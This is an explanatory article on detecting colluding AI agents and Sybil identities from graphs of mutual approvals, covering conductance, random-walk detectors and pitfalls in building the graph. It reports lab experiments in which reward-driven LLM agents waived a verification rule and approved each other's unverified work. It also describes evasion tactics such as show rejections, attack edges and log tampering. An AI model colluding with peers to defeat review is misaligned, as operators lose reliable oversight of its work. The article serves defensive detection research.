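# Detecting colluding AI agents from the graph of their mutual endorsements

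## AI agents that approve each other's work, and the Sybil problem

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Agents produce more work than people can check, so organisations let agents check each other, which is called multi-agent oversight. One agent does the work, and another reviews it and must approve it before it goes through. This is a safeguard only if approval depends on the quality of the work. If two agents approve each other's work regardless of quality, the record still looks like diligent review.

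Sybil detection, which computer scientists developed to find fake accounts in social networks, is one way to look for such agents. It examines the endorsement graph, a network of agents linked by their endorsements, and ignores the content of the work. An endorsement is any recorded act by which one agent vouches for another or its work, such as an approval, an accept verdict, a supporting vote or a high rating. A group is suspicious if its members endorse each other heavily and have few links to anyone else, though how suspicious depends on what else could produce such a group.

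### Agents as reviewers of code

AI agents already review each other's work in large numbers in software development. On GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together, changes are proposed through pull requests, and many teams require someone other than the author to approve a change before it merges into the main version. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2,830,284 pull requests that agents wrote between January 2024 and April 2026. AI products reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The reviewer was the same product as the author in 208,145 cases and a different one in 45,269 (a few pull requests had both). The share is higher in popular projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests, of which 12,975 received some review, and agents were the only reviewers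 for 59% of those.

GitHub now lets its AI assistant, Copilot, approve pull requests as well as review them. On 27 August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. Five days later, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that count toward the number a project requires. This setting is off by default.

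Agents' approvals can count even without such a setting. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined twelve weeks of records at Bashi AI, a London start-up where agents acted through three people's GitHub accounts. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main branch needed a passing test and an approval from a second account, and all 263 merges in the study met the rule. But for 71 of them, the only approval was one an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, and 57 of those 71 changes also carried an agent's markers.

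Nobody at Bashi AI colluded. The lead had set up the workflow this way. Most of the approvals went through a script that first checked that the tests had passed, and some relayed a decision the lead had made in person. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which ones. This makes approval records hard to interpret, because the account named in a record may not be the party that decided.

### Two agents and a rule they cannot follow

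AI agents have improperly approved each other's work, at least in the laboratory. In *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built an environment in which two agents must verify each other's work but cannot do so while following the rules. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reuses the environment with its prompts unchanged and describes it in detail.

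The agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent receives its own task, for example a Python function and its specification. It writes and runs tests, then records whether the function has a bug. The agents exchange messages about their evidence, and each submits a verdict, ACCEPT or REJECT, on whether the other did its task correctly. Under the rule, each verdict must rest on the complete raw log of the other agent's tool calls, not a summary. Cahyono's version allows two rounds of messages, where Shi and colleagues allowed five, and limits each message to 200 characters. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, so they never fit, and the rule permits only REJECT.

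The reward gives agents a reason to break the rule. An agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges its work correctly. When both have done their tasks correctly, each earns 20 points if both accept and nothing if both reject. Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive when both agents accept despite the rule, and collusion appeared in 94% of trajectories (whole runs of episodes) across ten models. In some pairs, it began when the agents explicitly agreed in the channel to accept each other's summaries. In the others, it began when one agent privately relaxed the rule, and no message contains a deal.

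The reward triggers the collusion. Cahyono ran fifteen pairs of agents on each of three models for ten episodes without a reward, and no pair colluded. With the reward, the pairs chosen for study reached their second mutual acceptance after an average of about three episodes for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and six or seven for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

The experiment's design explains much of the high 94% rate. An agent that obeys the rule must reject all good work, so accepting a summary is a fairly sensible way to cope with a broken procedure. Cahyono gives a similar explanation for how the collusion starts, though it continues after the reward that started it is gone. The collusion also had limits. In a small side experiment with GPT-6-Luna, Bob submitted a wrong answer, admitted that it might be wrong, and asked Alice for a favour. Colluding agents in Alice's role accepted in 2 of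 27 cases. When an auditor asked colluding agents whether the full log had arrived, they told the truth in all 60 answers, even though their partner lost points as a result.

These agents waived a rule about evidence, but they generally did not approve work they had reason to think was bad. The difference matters a great deal to an operator, but an endorsement graph doesn't show it, because both kinds of approval appear as a link from Alice to Bob. The environment also has only two agents, too few for some to form a group that excludes others. It shows that improper mutual approval happens, but gives little idea of what pattern it would form among hundreds of agents.

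### One party behind many identities

Approvals can also be worthless because the approvers are all the same party. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this problem after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files or do calculations for each other without a central operator. Such systems use redundancy to guard against faulty machines. For example, a user keeps copies of a file on several machines and trusts that they will not all fail. But the user knows the other machines only by the identities they present. If one faulty entity presents many identities, the user may store every copy on the same machine.

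Douceur proved that letting members vouch for newcomers does not by itself keep out Sybils. Suppose a system admits any identity that q accepted identities vouch for. A group of at least q attackers can then vouch for an unlimited number of invented identities. A smaller group can do the same if it has enough computing resources to pass the entrance test q extra times, since it can first create q false members that vouch for the rest. With q = 2, a single attacker with the resources of three minimal machines is enough. Douceur concluded more generally that a system without a central authority to certify identities cannot exclude Sybils, except under assumptions about equal resources and simultaneous testing that no large system meets.

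AI agents make the attack even cheaper. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, describes the marginal cost of another agent identity as near zero. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly ninety agents per person, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Running that many agents becomes an attack when they vote as if they were independent parties.

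*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found something much closer to an attack in ERC-8004, a public standard for recording AI agents' identities and client ratings on a blockchain. The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet. The study traced reviewers' wallets back to the account that first sent them money, and treated reviewers with a common source as Sybils. This test flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base, the three blockchains in the study. Without the flagged ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid rating left.

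These percentages depend on the accuracy of the funding test, and unrelated customers who withdraw money from the same exchange could also share a first funder. However, the largest groups also rated many agents with the same scores and labels, which independent clients would be unlikely to do. The funding records, which are separate from the ratings, first exposed these reviewers.

### Links as evidence

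Often there is no money trail, or only the company that holds it may look at it. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposed looking for evidence in the network itself, using a graph in which a link means that two people know and trust each other. An attacker can invent any number of identities, called Sybils, but has to win over a real person for every link into the honest region, the part of the graph that keeps to the rules. These links are called attack edges, and their number stays small however many Sybils there are. They form a bottleneck, because removing a few of them disconnects a large block of nodes. The bottleneck can be measured by conductance, the number of links leaving a group divided by the sum of its members' link counts. Yu and colleagues argued that ordinary social networks tend not to have such a bottleneck.

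All of this depends on links being hard to get. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to markets where AI agents buy services, and makes links expensive by basing them on payments. A provider's rating depends on chains of payments that connect it to parties the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost an attacker 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard rule that compares buyers by similarity. In code review, however, a competent agent can earn an honest reviewer's approval without paying, by doing decent work.

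### Three explanations for the same approvals

Suppose a detector finds a dozen agents that approve each other's work nearly every time and rarely deal with anyone else. They may be Sybils, identities that one party runs. If so, the deception is that one party is posing as twelve, and the best evidence concerns ownership: who registered the accounts, who pays for them, and whose credentials they use. An operator who has that evidence can count the dozen as one and hardly needs the graph.

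Agents that approve each other's work may be distinct agents that collude, rather than Sybils. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the usual definition of collusion, in which several actors deviate together from the rules they are under to gain an advantage at the expense of others. The coordination can be explicit or tacit, and the pairs in Shi and colleagues' environment showed both kinds. Ownership records don't reveal collusion, because the agents may have different owners and run on different models, or may all belong to one company that never wanted them to collude. The distinction between colluding agents and Sybils is not perfectly sharp either because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, anyone can copy an agent, alter it slightly and start it again at almost no cost. Whether the original and the copy count as one agent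 or two is then a matter of definition.

The remaining explanation is honest agreement. The dozen may approve each other's work because the work is good. Or they may share a blind spot, most obviously when they run on the same model, and sincerely approve the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, analyse the simplest version, in which two models judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

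FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by the correlation. If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, they jointly accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, even without any coordination, they jointly accept about 2.9%, nearly six times as many.

Choosing reviewers from different model families makes their judgments only somewhat more independent. Gorbett and colleagues read the judgments of 15 open-weight models from their internal activations and measured a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second way of reading the activations. Adding more reviewers also has a limited effect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine leading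 models provides about as much independent information as two votes.

It is hard to tell distinct agents that collude from honest agents that agree, but the pattern of endorsements alone might be enough. An honest reviewer should approve good work whoever wrote it, while a colluder favours its partners, so colluders' approvals should cluster in ways that the quality of the work doesn't explain.

But honest approvals can also cluster. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that, among pull requests that Copilot wrote and at least one AI product reviewed, 95.7% had a review from Copilot itself. If those reviews were approvals, they would form a tight cluster on an endorsement graph, and Copilot's integrated workflow would be enough to explain it without collusion. Colluders may also endorse agents outside their group. When Cahyono paired a colluding agent with a new partner that had no memory of any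 arrangement, the agent still accepted the partner's unverified work in more than half of its verdicts. In a larger population, such an agent would endorse honest and dishonest agents alike, leaving no closed group to detect.

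## Building an endorsement graph from agent records

To turn agent logs into an endorsement graph, a builder has to decide what a node stands for, which acts count as endorsements and how to draw the links. Poor choices can make a suspicious group appear where there is none, or hide a real one, before any detection method runs.

### What a node stands for

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things an AI identity can refer to. A model is a set of trained weights. An agent is a model set up for a role, with instructions, tools and credentials. A workload is one running copy of an agent. A delegated identity is a permission to act for a particular person or organisation. One agent configuration can run as thousands of workloads at once, so the same activity could give a graph with one node or thousands, depending on whether each node represents an agent or a workload.

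The graph loses evidence of collusion when its nodes are too small or too large. If a reviewer starts afresh for every pull request and each running copy gets its own node, each node endorses only once, so no pair builds up a history. With one node per model, all of Copilot's reviews of Copilot's own pull requests become a single node endorsing itself.

For collusion that develops over time, the natural node is the agent that carries memory, because the arrangement has to persist somewhere. According to *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), an agent can outlive a chat, a model version or the machine it runs on. A builder should therefore keep the same node through a model upgrade but record the date, since the new model may review differently. Zhou, Wang and Yang's *GUARDIAN* instead gives each agent a new node at every step of a discussion. This suits its purpose of tracing how an error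 spreads through a conversation, but it leaves too few reviews per node to show favouritism.

To detect Sybils, each node should represent an operator. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal (the party behind the addresses) rather than per address. Identifying the principal takes care. On Base, one platform's account received 6,975 agent identities at registration and transferred 6,909 of them to distinct addresses. Treating the first recipient as the operator would have merged thousands of agents into one node.

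The safest course is to store each endorsement with the most specific identity available, along with the agent, model and operator that identity belongs to, and to build the graph at more than one level. Many organisations can't do this yet. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the codes that let a program use a service. If two agents share a key and the log records only the key, no later analysis can tell them apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes proposals for giving individual AI instances unique identifiers, but says they are too new to assess.

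### What counts as an endorsement

Formal verdicts are the best records for building the graph, because the reviewer had to choose between approving and rejecting, and the choice had consequences. Votes are nearly as good if each proposal has a known author. Two agents that vote for a third party's proposal have agreed with each other, but neither has endorsed the other.

A rating is hard to interpret as an endorsement unless its scale is known. In the ERC-8004 records, Xiong and colleagues found that ratings under the tag "review" mixed a 0–5 scale with a 0–100 scale, so a 4 could be near the top or the bottom. On Base, all 2,946 records under the tag "trade" had the value zero. Counting every feedback record as an endorsement would turn these records into thousands of supporting links in the graph.

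Supportive messages are the weakest evidence of endorsement, though some systems use them. In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a model label each message as support, question or information. The results can depend heavily on the labelling method. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) analysed the logs of a small German wiki that thousands of agents had turned into a message board for sharing task answers. Murtuza's first keyword list, made up of ordinary words such as "message" and "reply", marked 33 of 13,692 page edits as communication. After Murtuza read samples and added the agents' own vocabulary, such as "relay" and "cohort", the count rose to 4,320. A graph built from the first list would have been almost empty. It is better to keep messages in a separate layer from verdicts, partly because writing "looks good" in a chat doesn't get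 code merged.

Rejections belong in the data too. Nine approvals mean one thing after nine reviews and another after thirty.

### Direction, weight and date

An endorsement runs from reviewer to author, so the graph should start out directed. Each link should record how many times the first agent reviewed the second's work and how many of those reviews were approvals. The difference is the number of rejections, so links don't need a separate positive or negative sign. Repeated approvals of the same work should count once, because otherwise one busy pair can dominate the graph. On Base, for example, Xiong and colleagues counted 1,181 feedback records from one reviewer for a single agent.

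The dates of endorsements matter because collusion can start and stop. Academic publishing offers a close parallel. Some journals cite each other heavily to raise their impact factor, a ranking based on recent citations, and Clarivate, which publishes the rankings, suspends journals it catches. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) introduced CIDRE, a detector for such groups that uses a separate directed graph for each year. In the graph for 2011, it flagged *Laser Physics* and *Laser Physics Letters*, after citations from the first to the second had doubled in a year from 987 to 1,984. A single graph of the whole decade would have made that jump harder to see.

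An endorsement graph for agents would need to cover much shorter periods than a year, because collusion emerged within a few episodes in Cahyono's experiment. But in a short period, any one reviewer reviews any one author only a few times, which makes favouritism hard to tell from luck, as the arithmetic below shows. Overlapping windows of several lengths are a reasonable compromise.

### Who reviews whom

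The main confound is how reviews are assigned. If four agents maintain the same software and the workflow sends each one's changes to the other three, they will approve each other often and outsiders hardly ever. On a graph of raw approval counts, they will look like a closed ring, though the pattern only reflects who was assigned to review whom.

Kojaku and colleagues used citation data to test three standard methods of community detection, which search for groups of densely linked nodes, against 22 groups of journals that had been caught and suspended. None of the methods matched any of the groups. They found research fields instead, because journals in the same field naturally cite each other. CIDRE, an algorithm that first discounts the citations expected from journals' fields and sizes, matched 12 of the 22 groups.

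How to discount depends on whether agents choose what they review. If a scheduler assigns the reviews, the builder should take the assignments as given and ask only how often each review ended in approval. If agents pick their own reviews, the choice is itself evidence, and dividing by the number of reviews throws it away. In that case CIDRE's approach fits better. It calculates the expected number of links from i to j as

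λᵢⱼ = sᵢ(out) · sⱼ(in) · Λ / (S(out) · S(in)),

where sᵢ(out) is everything i gives, sⱼ(in) is everything j receives, Λ is the total flow from i's field to j's field, and S(out) and S(in) are the totals that i's field gives and j's field receives. With only one field, this reduces to a simple proportion. If a reviewer gave 100 of a team's 3,000 approvals and an author received 60 of them, the expected number from one to the other is 100 × 60 / 3,000, or 2.

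The fields matter a lot in this formula. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, ran a variant of CIDRE's test with and without them. Without fields, the test flagged 11.6% of all journals instead of 3.4%, and the flags were much less specific to journals that Clarivate had suspended. For agents, the counterpart of a field is a project or a type of task. But if the fields are so narrow that a ring of colluders becomes a field of its own, the total expected traffic inside it equals the total observed traffic, so the average excess is zero.

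Builders must also choose which pairs to test before looking at the outcome. To test whether agents coordinated their edits to the wiki's pages, Murtuza compared pairs of nearby edits with randomly relabelled ones. The first version returned a highly significant result, p ≈ 0.0005. But the code had already dropped every pair in which both edits came from the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were between different agents, and no relabelling could produce more cross-agent pairs. With the error fixed, the deviation from chance was in the opposite direction, towards single agents making several edits in a row. Adding eight shared, general pages, such as the wiki's front page, also raised the number of candidate pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. A repository that every agent contributes to could inflate an endorsement graph in the same way.

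### Correcting for leniency and quality

Approval rates still differ for honest reasons once assignment is out of the way. Some reviewers are lenient, and some authors do good work. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, write the average support that judge j gives to candidate c as

P(j, c) = μ + aⱼ + b_c + γⱼc.

Here μ is the overall average, aⱼ is the judge's leniency, b_c is the candidate's quality, and γⱼc, the only term that can reveal favouritism, is whatever is particular to that judge and candidate.

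Awuni and colleagues applied this to four families of AI models that judged answers from the same four families. How much more a judge supported its own family than the others tracked the quality of each family's answers almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95). The Qwen models favoured their own by 16 percentage points, largely because Qwen's answers were better, and the Yi models did not favour their own at all. To separate bias from quality, the researchers then compared the support each candidate got from its own family's judge with the support it got from the other judges. On this measure, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own by 7.6 points.

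In that experiment every judge handed out the same total amount of support, so leniency could not vary. In code review it can, and the builder has to remove the effects of both the reviewer's leniency and the author's usual pass rate. Adding these effects together can predict rates above 100% when approval is high. For example, if a team approves 70% of work overall, a reviewer approves 90%, and an author's work passes 85% of the time, adding the two differences to the average predicts a rate of 105%. Using odds avoids this. The three rates are odds of about 2.33, 9 and 5.67 to 1, so the expected odds for the pair are roughly 9 × 5.67 / 2.33, or 22 to 1, which is a rate of 96%. Ten approvals in ten reviews would then be the most likely result. With many agents, a logistic regression does the same calculation for everyone at once.

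Each agent's rates should come from its dealings with agents other than its partner in the pair under test. Otherwise a colluder's favours to its partner make the colluder look lenient in general and the partner's work look better than it is. This correction is impossible for a ring that reviews only its own members, because it has no outside dealings. The operator would have to assign outsiders to review some of the ring's work, preferably at random.

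Evidence of quality from outside the graph also helps. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates the bias of AI judges after adjusting for reference scores, mostly from people. When Awuni and colleagues added human annotators' consensus to their analysis, the judges' preference for their own model family did not shrink. These judges gave their own family 3 to 8 points of extra support without any coordination, so an excess of that size between two agents on the same model is not evidence of collusion.

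Some excess links have honest causes and remain after every correction. One of the groups CIDRE found arose because two crystallography journals told authors who used a certain program to cite the paper describing it, which appeared in a third journal. An approval script like the one at Bashi AI could produce the same kind of excess.

### How many reviews it takes

A team of 20 agents in which each reviews every other has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, counting Alice's reviews of Bob's work separately from Bob's reviews of Alice's. If nobody colludes and each review independently has a 70% chance of approval, the expected number of pairs that look suspicious by luck is 380 times the probability that a given pair shows the suspicious pattern.

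| Approvals for one pair | Normal approval rate | Probability by chance | Expected pairs among 380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more in 10 | 70% | 0.15 | 57 |
| 10 in 10 | 70% | 0.028 | 11 |
| 18 or more in 20 | 70% | 0.035 | 13 |
| 20 in 20 | 70% | 0.0008 | 0.3 |
| 20 in 20 | 90% | 0.12 | 46 |

With ten reviews per pair, a rule that flags nine or more approvals would flag 57 innocent pairs, including 11 with perfect records. With twenty reviews per pair, perfect records are rare among innocent pairs, but covering all 380 pairs takes 7,600 reviews. Colluders could also reject two pieces of work for show, which would give them a record similar to those of 13 honest pairs.

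Detecting collusion takes far more data in teams with high approval rates. If the normal rate is 90%, 68 approvals in a row are about as surprising as 20 in a row at 70%. Real reviews are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because an agent may be reviewing similar changes and missing the same kind of problem each time.

CIDRE corrects for the large number of pairs with the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the pairs by their probability under chance and accepts the ℓ least probable if the last of them has a probability of at most ℓ × α / M, where M is the number of pairs and α is 0.01. In the 20-agent team, a pair with twenty approvals out of twenty would pass only if at least 31 pairs had that record. A ring of six has 30 ordered pairs, so six agents that always approved each other would narrowly escape detection.

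Looking for groups rather than pairs makes smaller amounts of data useful, because reviews can be pooled. Suppose four agents have ten reviews per ordered pair, or 120 in total, and approve 108 of them (90%). For a single pair, a 90% approval rate over ten reviews is unremarkable, as the first row of the table shows. For the whole group, the probability of at least 108 approvals at a normal rate of 70% is about 1 in 7 million. Although there are 4,845 ways to choose four agents from 20, the expected number of groups reaching this total by chance is still below 0.001.

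### Counting only approvals of faulty work

Reviewers are supposed to approve good work, so most approvals carry little information. Suppose that a quarter of all submissions are faulty, and that an honest reviewer approves 20% of the faulty ones and about 87% of the sound ones, which again gives 70% overall. Twenty reviews will include about five faulty pieces. An honest reviewer approves all five with a probability of 0.0003, so this should happen 0.12 times among 380 pairs. This is rarer than twenty approvals in twenty, and it stays just as rare if the reviewer rejects a couple of sound pieces to look honest.

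Counting only approvals of faulty work is also fairer to good authors. An agent that never submits faulty work would get twenty approvals out of twenty from about one of its 19 honest reviewers. That pair would look suspicious in a count of all approvals, but the restricted count excludes it.

Counting only approvals of faulty work leaves less data and takes longer. If only 5% of submissions are faulty, it takes 100 reviews per pair to collect five, and somebody has to discover the faults, perhaps months later. Operators can avoid the wait by planting faulty work. Agents with shared blind spots can still look like colluders, and the count misses some collusion. Cahyono's agents, for example, waived the rule about evidence but rarely approved work they had reason to doubt. Only a count of all approvals, or a check of whether the reviewer looked at the evidence, would detect them, so a builder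 should keep both counts.

### What is lost without direction

Most Sybil detectors expect an undirected graph, as *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) notes. This loses no information about friendships, because they are mutual. *SybilFuse* (2018) contrasts Facebook's mutual links with Twitter, where one user can follow another without being followed back. Approvals between agents can also go one way, so an undirected graph would lose who approved whom.

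One way to remove direction is to link two agents whenever either has endorsed the other. This lets colluders create attack edges on their own by approving honest agents' work. Suppose five colluders in the team of 20 are all linked to each other by ten links, and honest agents' approvals of their work add another four. The group's conductance is 4 / 24, or 0.17, which is low enough to stand out. If the colluders then approve work by honest agents in 30 new pairings, conductance rises to 34 / 54, or 0.63, and the group looks well connected to the rest of the team, even though no honest agent has given them a new endorsement.

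The alternative is to draw a link only when the endorsement is mutual. This removes the links an agent can create on its own, but it also removes every one-way favour and every agent that reviews without writing anything. Mutual links can also be easy to get. *SybilFrame* (2015) points out that many Twitter users follow back anyone who follows them, out of courtesy or to gain followers.

One-way favours are common where people have looked for them. Mohasel Arjomandi tested CIDRE on 15 pairs of journals that Clarivate had named for the years 2018 to 2023, and it detected none of them. Some were missing from the data, but two were well covered and show a different problem. The large journal *Optik* had given excess citations to the small *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*. CIDRE correctly marked the link as excessive, and excess citations from the group made up 83% of the citations the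 small journal received, but under 6% of those *Optik* gave. CIDRE drops any journal below 15% on both giving and receiving, so it dropped *Optik* and no group remained. Lowering the threshold for giving joined unrelated journals into groups of up to 3,056.

Looking only at the support each journal received, and measuring how much of it was excessive, worked better. This flagged 10 of 28 suspended journals, or 36%, against 7% of unsuspended journals of similar size. Among agents, the same pattern would be a busy reviewer that approves one author's work without scrutiny but treats hundreds of others properly. A builder who needs an undirected graph should therefore convert last, after computing the excess in each direction, and keep the directed version.

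### Keeping the records intact

All of this assumes that the log is accurate, but colluders have reason to change it. They could delete an embarrassing approval or invent rejections to look strict. The log should therefore be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes leave a detectable trace. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which software around each agent signs every outgoing message, so that others can verify which agent sent it and for whom. Each agent also keeps a signed record of who sent what and when, for later investigation. Someone has to be able to combine these records, because one agent's record may look harmless on its own. In one of the paper's experiments, several agents each asked a professor's agent about a single weekday, then pooled the answers to reconstruct the week's calendar.

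Signatures prove who wrote an entry but not that the log is complete, because two colluders can leave the same exchange out of both their records. It is safer for the platform that runs the workflow to write the log, including assignments and rejections, and to prevent agents from editing it. An intact log can still contain dishonest entries. ERC-8004 flags withdrawn feedback instead of deleting it, which is good practice. But Xiong and colleagues found that about 99% or more of the feedback on each blockchain came with no proof of a payment or a task, so the permanent record may include ratings for work that never took place.

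Records also go missing without any bad intent. CIDRE missed one suspended group because the two papers responsible had been retracted and were missing from the database, and it detected the group once Kojaku and colleagues added them back. In the open data that Mohasel Arjomandi used, some publishers had not supplied their reference lists, and seven journals that Clarivate had suspended for self-citation appeared to have no self-citations. Murtuza at first could not match any of 5,217 deletions on the wiki to their pages because the page names were written differently in two files. Fixing the names matched 3,969 of the deletions. An agent may have no suspicious endorsements on record only because its records were lost, so agents with missing records should be marked as unobserved in the graph.

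## How conductance-based detection works and what it assumes

The graph is undirected, and a link means that two agents have endorsed each other. A detector has to find groups with low conductance. A large graph contains too many groups to check one by one, so the main detectors use random walks, which move at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour.

### Conductance on a graph of twenty agents

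For a group S of agents, the cut is the set of links with one end inside S and the other outside. The volume of S is the sum of its members' link counts, so a link inside the group counts twice and a link that leaves it counts once. The conductance of S is

φ(S) = |cut(S)| / vol(S),

where |cut(S)| is the number of links in the cut. It is 0 for a group with no outside links and 1 for a group whose members have no links to each other.

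In an example network of 20 agents, 14 are honest and 6 collude. Each honest agent has mutual endorsements with 6 other honest agents, which makes 14 × 6 / 2 = 42 links. The colluders form a ring, each linked to the two beside it, which makes 6 links. Two honest agents are also linked to one colluder each, which adds 2 attack edges and brings the total to 50 links. The colluders' volume is 6 × 2 + 2 = 14, so their conductance is 2 / 14, or about 0.14.

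For comparison, a random group of six honest agents has about 37 link ends on average, 36 from honest links and just under one from attack edges. Each honest link has both ends inside the group with probability (6 × 5) / (14 × 13), or 0.165, so about seven of the 42 honest links do. Those seven account for 14 of the 37 ends. The other 23 lead out of the group, so the conductance is about 23/37, or 0.62.

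The colluders stand out because they have so few outside links. They don't endorse each other much, and endorsing each other more would make them easier to find. If all six endorsed each other, they would have 15 internal links and a conductance of 2 / 32, or 0.06.

Comparing the colluders with six random honest agents may make detection look easier than it is, though, because honest agents may also form closed groups. Fourteen honest agents with six links each could be two teams of seven, in which everyone endorses all their team-mates and no other honest agents. If each team also has one of the attack edges, its conductance is 1 / 43, or 0.02, so it looks far more closed than the colluders do. A low value is suspicious only if honest agents don't split up like this, and a builder can't determine that from the formula.

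Conductance is harder for an attacker to fake than other properties of a graph. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, in *SoK*, considered an attacker who builds an exact copy of the honest region and connects it to the original with attack edges. The distribution of link counts looks the same even with no attack edges. With a single attack edge, the longest distance between two nodes at most doubles. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, falls by no more than a constant factor. The conductance of the whole graph is the lowest value for any group with at most half the total volume. To keep it unchanged, the attacker needs on the order of φ m log(1/φ) attack edges, where m is the number of honest links and φ is the honest region's conductance. In a Facebook graph with 816,886 links, adding 8,119 attack edges lowered the estimated conductance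 from 0.020 to 0.005, a drop that a detector could notice. With ten times as many attack edges, the estimate returned to 0.020.

With 20 agents, there are 524,287 ways to divide them into two groups, and a computer can try them all. For large graphs, finding the group with the lowest conductance is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. One shortcut is to start from a trusted agent and keep adding whichever neighbour gives the lowest conductance. Alvisi and colleagues describe an attack that defeats this shortcut with two attack edges. The attacker attaches a long strip of Sybils to one honest node, with each Sybil linked to the two before it and the two after it. As the search moves along the strip, the number of links leaving the group stays the same while the group's volume grows, so conductance keeps falling and the search adds every Sybil.

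### From a bottleneck to a random walk

Random walks are less prone to this mistake because they spread out in every direction. Yu's *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* describes them as a way to grow a trusted group in a balanced way, so that it doesn't extend far into the Sybil region through one narrow opening.

A group's conductance is the probability that a walk at a random link end inside the group leaves it on the next step. In the 20-agent graph, a walk among the colluders leaves with a probability of 2 / 14, or about 14%, at each step. A walk among the honest agents crosses to the colluders with a probability of 2 / 86, or 2.3%, because the honest region's volume is 86. Either walk is likely to stay on its own side for some time.

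After enough steps, the probability of finding the walk at a given node settles at that node's share of all link ends, wherever the walk began. Every link is then equally likely to be the last one crossed. The colluders have 14 of the 100 link ends, so they receive 14% of visits. The mixing time is the number of steps the walk takes to get close to these probabilities.

A bottleneck makes the mixing time longer. By a standard result, the mixing time of a graph with n nodes and conductance φ lies between the order of 1/φ and the order of (log n)/φ². If φ stays above some fixed positive value as the graph grows, the mixing time is O(log n), meaning at most a constant times log n, and researchers call the graph fast mixing. These detectors rely on the honest region mixing fast on its own, and on the whole graph mixing more slowly once a large group of Sybils is attached by a few links.

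The walk settles only if the graph is connected and its nodes do not divide into two sets with links only between the sets. Agent workflows can easily break this condition. If some agents only write and others only review, and the graph links each author to its reviewers, the walk alternates between authors and reviewers forever. The usual remedy is to let the walk stay where it is half the time.

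Yu describes a simple detector in which a trusted node starts about n random walks, where n is the number of honest nodes. Each walk is as long as the honest region's mixing time, and the trusted node accepts every node where a walk ends. If honest nodes have similar numbers of links, a walk that never crosses an attack edge is about equally likely to end at any of them. So n such walks end at a large share of the honest nodes, and a constant multiple of n end at nearly all of them.

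The walks that do cross an attack edge are the source of error. For g attack edges and walks of w steps, Yu gives a bound on the probability of crossing from a random honest node:

P(escape) ≤ g w / n.

With a million honest nodes, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, the upper bound is 2%. It holds wherever the attacker places the attack edges, although honest nodes close to them do worse than average. The bound can be loose in a small graph. For four steps in the 20-agent graph, it is 8 / 14, or 57%, but the true figure is about 8% if the two honest agents with attack edges are not linked to each other and share no honest neighbour.

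### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

SybilGuard and its successor, SybilLimit, are for peer-to-peer systems, where no one holds the whole graph and each node has to decide for itself which others to accept. Running n walks to judge one unknown node would be wasteful, so in SybilLimit, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, two nodes compare samples of links instead.

Suppose the honest region has m links. One node picks about √m of them at random, another node independently does the same, and the first accepts the second if they have picked at least one link in common. Each link the second node picks misses the first node's sample with probability 1 − 1/√m. The probability that all √m of them miss is

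(1 − 1/√m)^√m ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37,

so the first node accepts the second with a probability of about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. This is the birthday paradox, by which a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing a shared birthday. If both nodes double their samples, the chance of a miss drops to about e⁻⁴, or 2%. With a million links, that takes 2,000 samples each.

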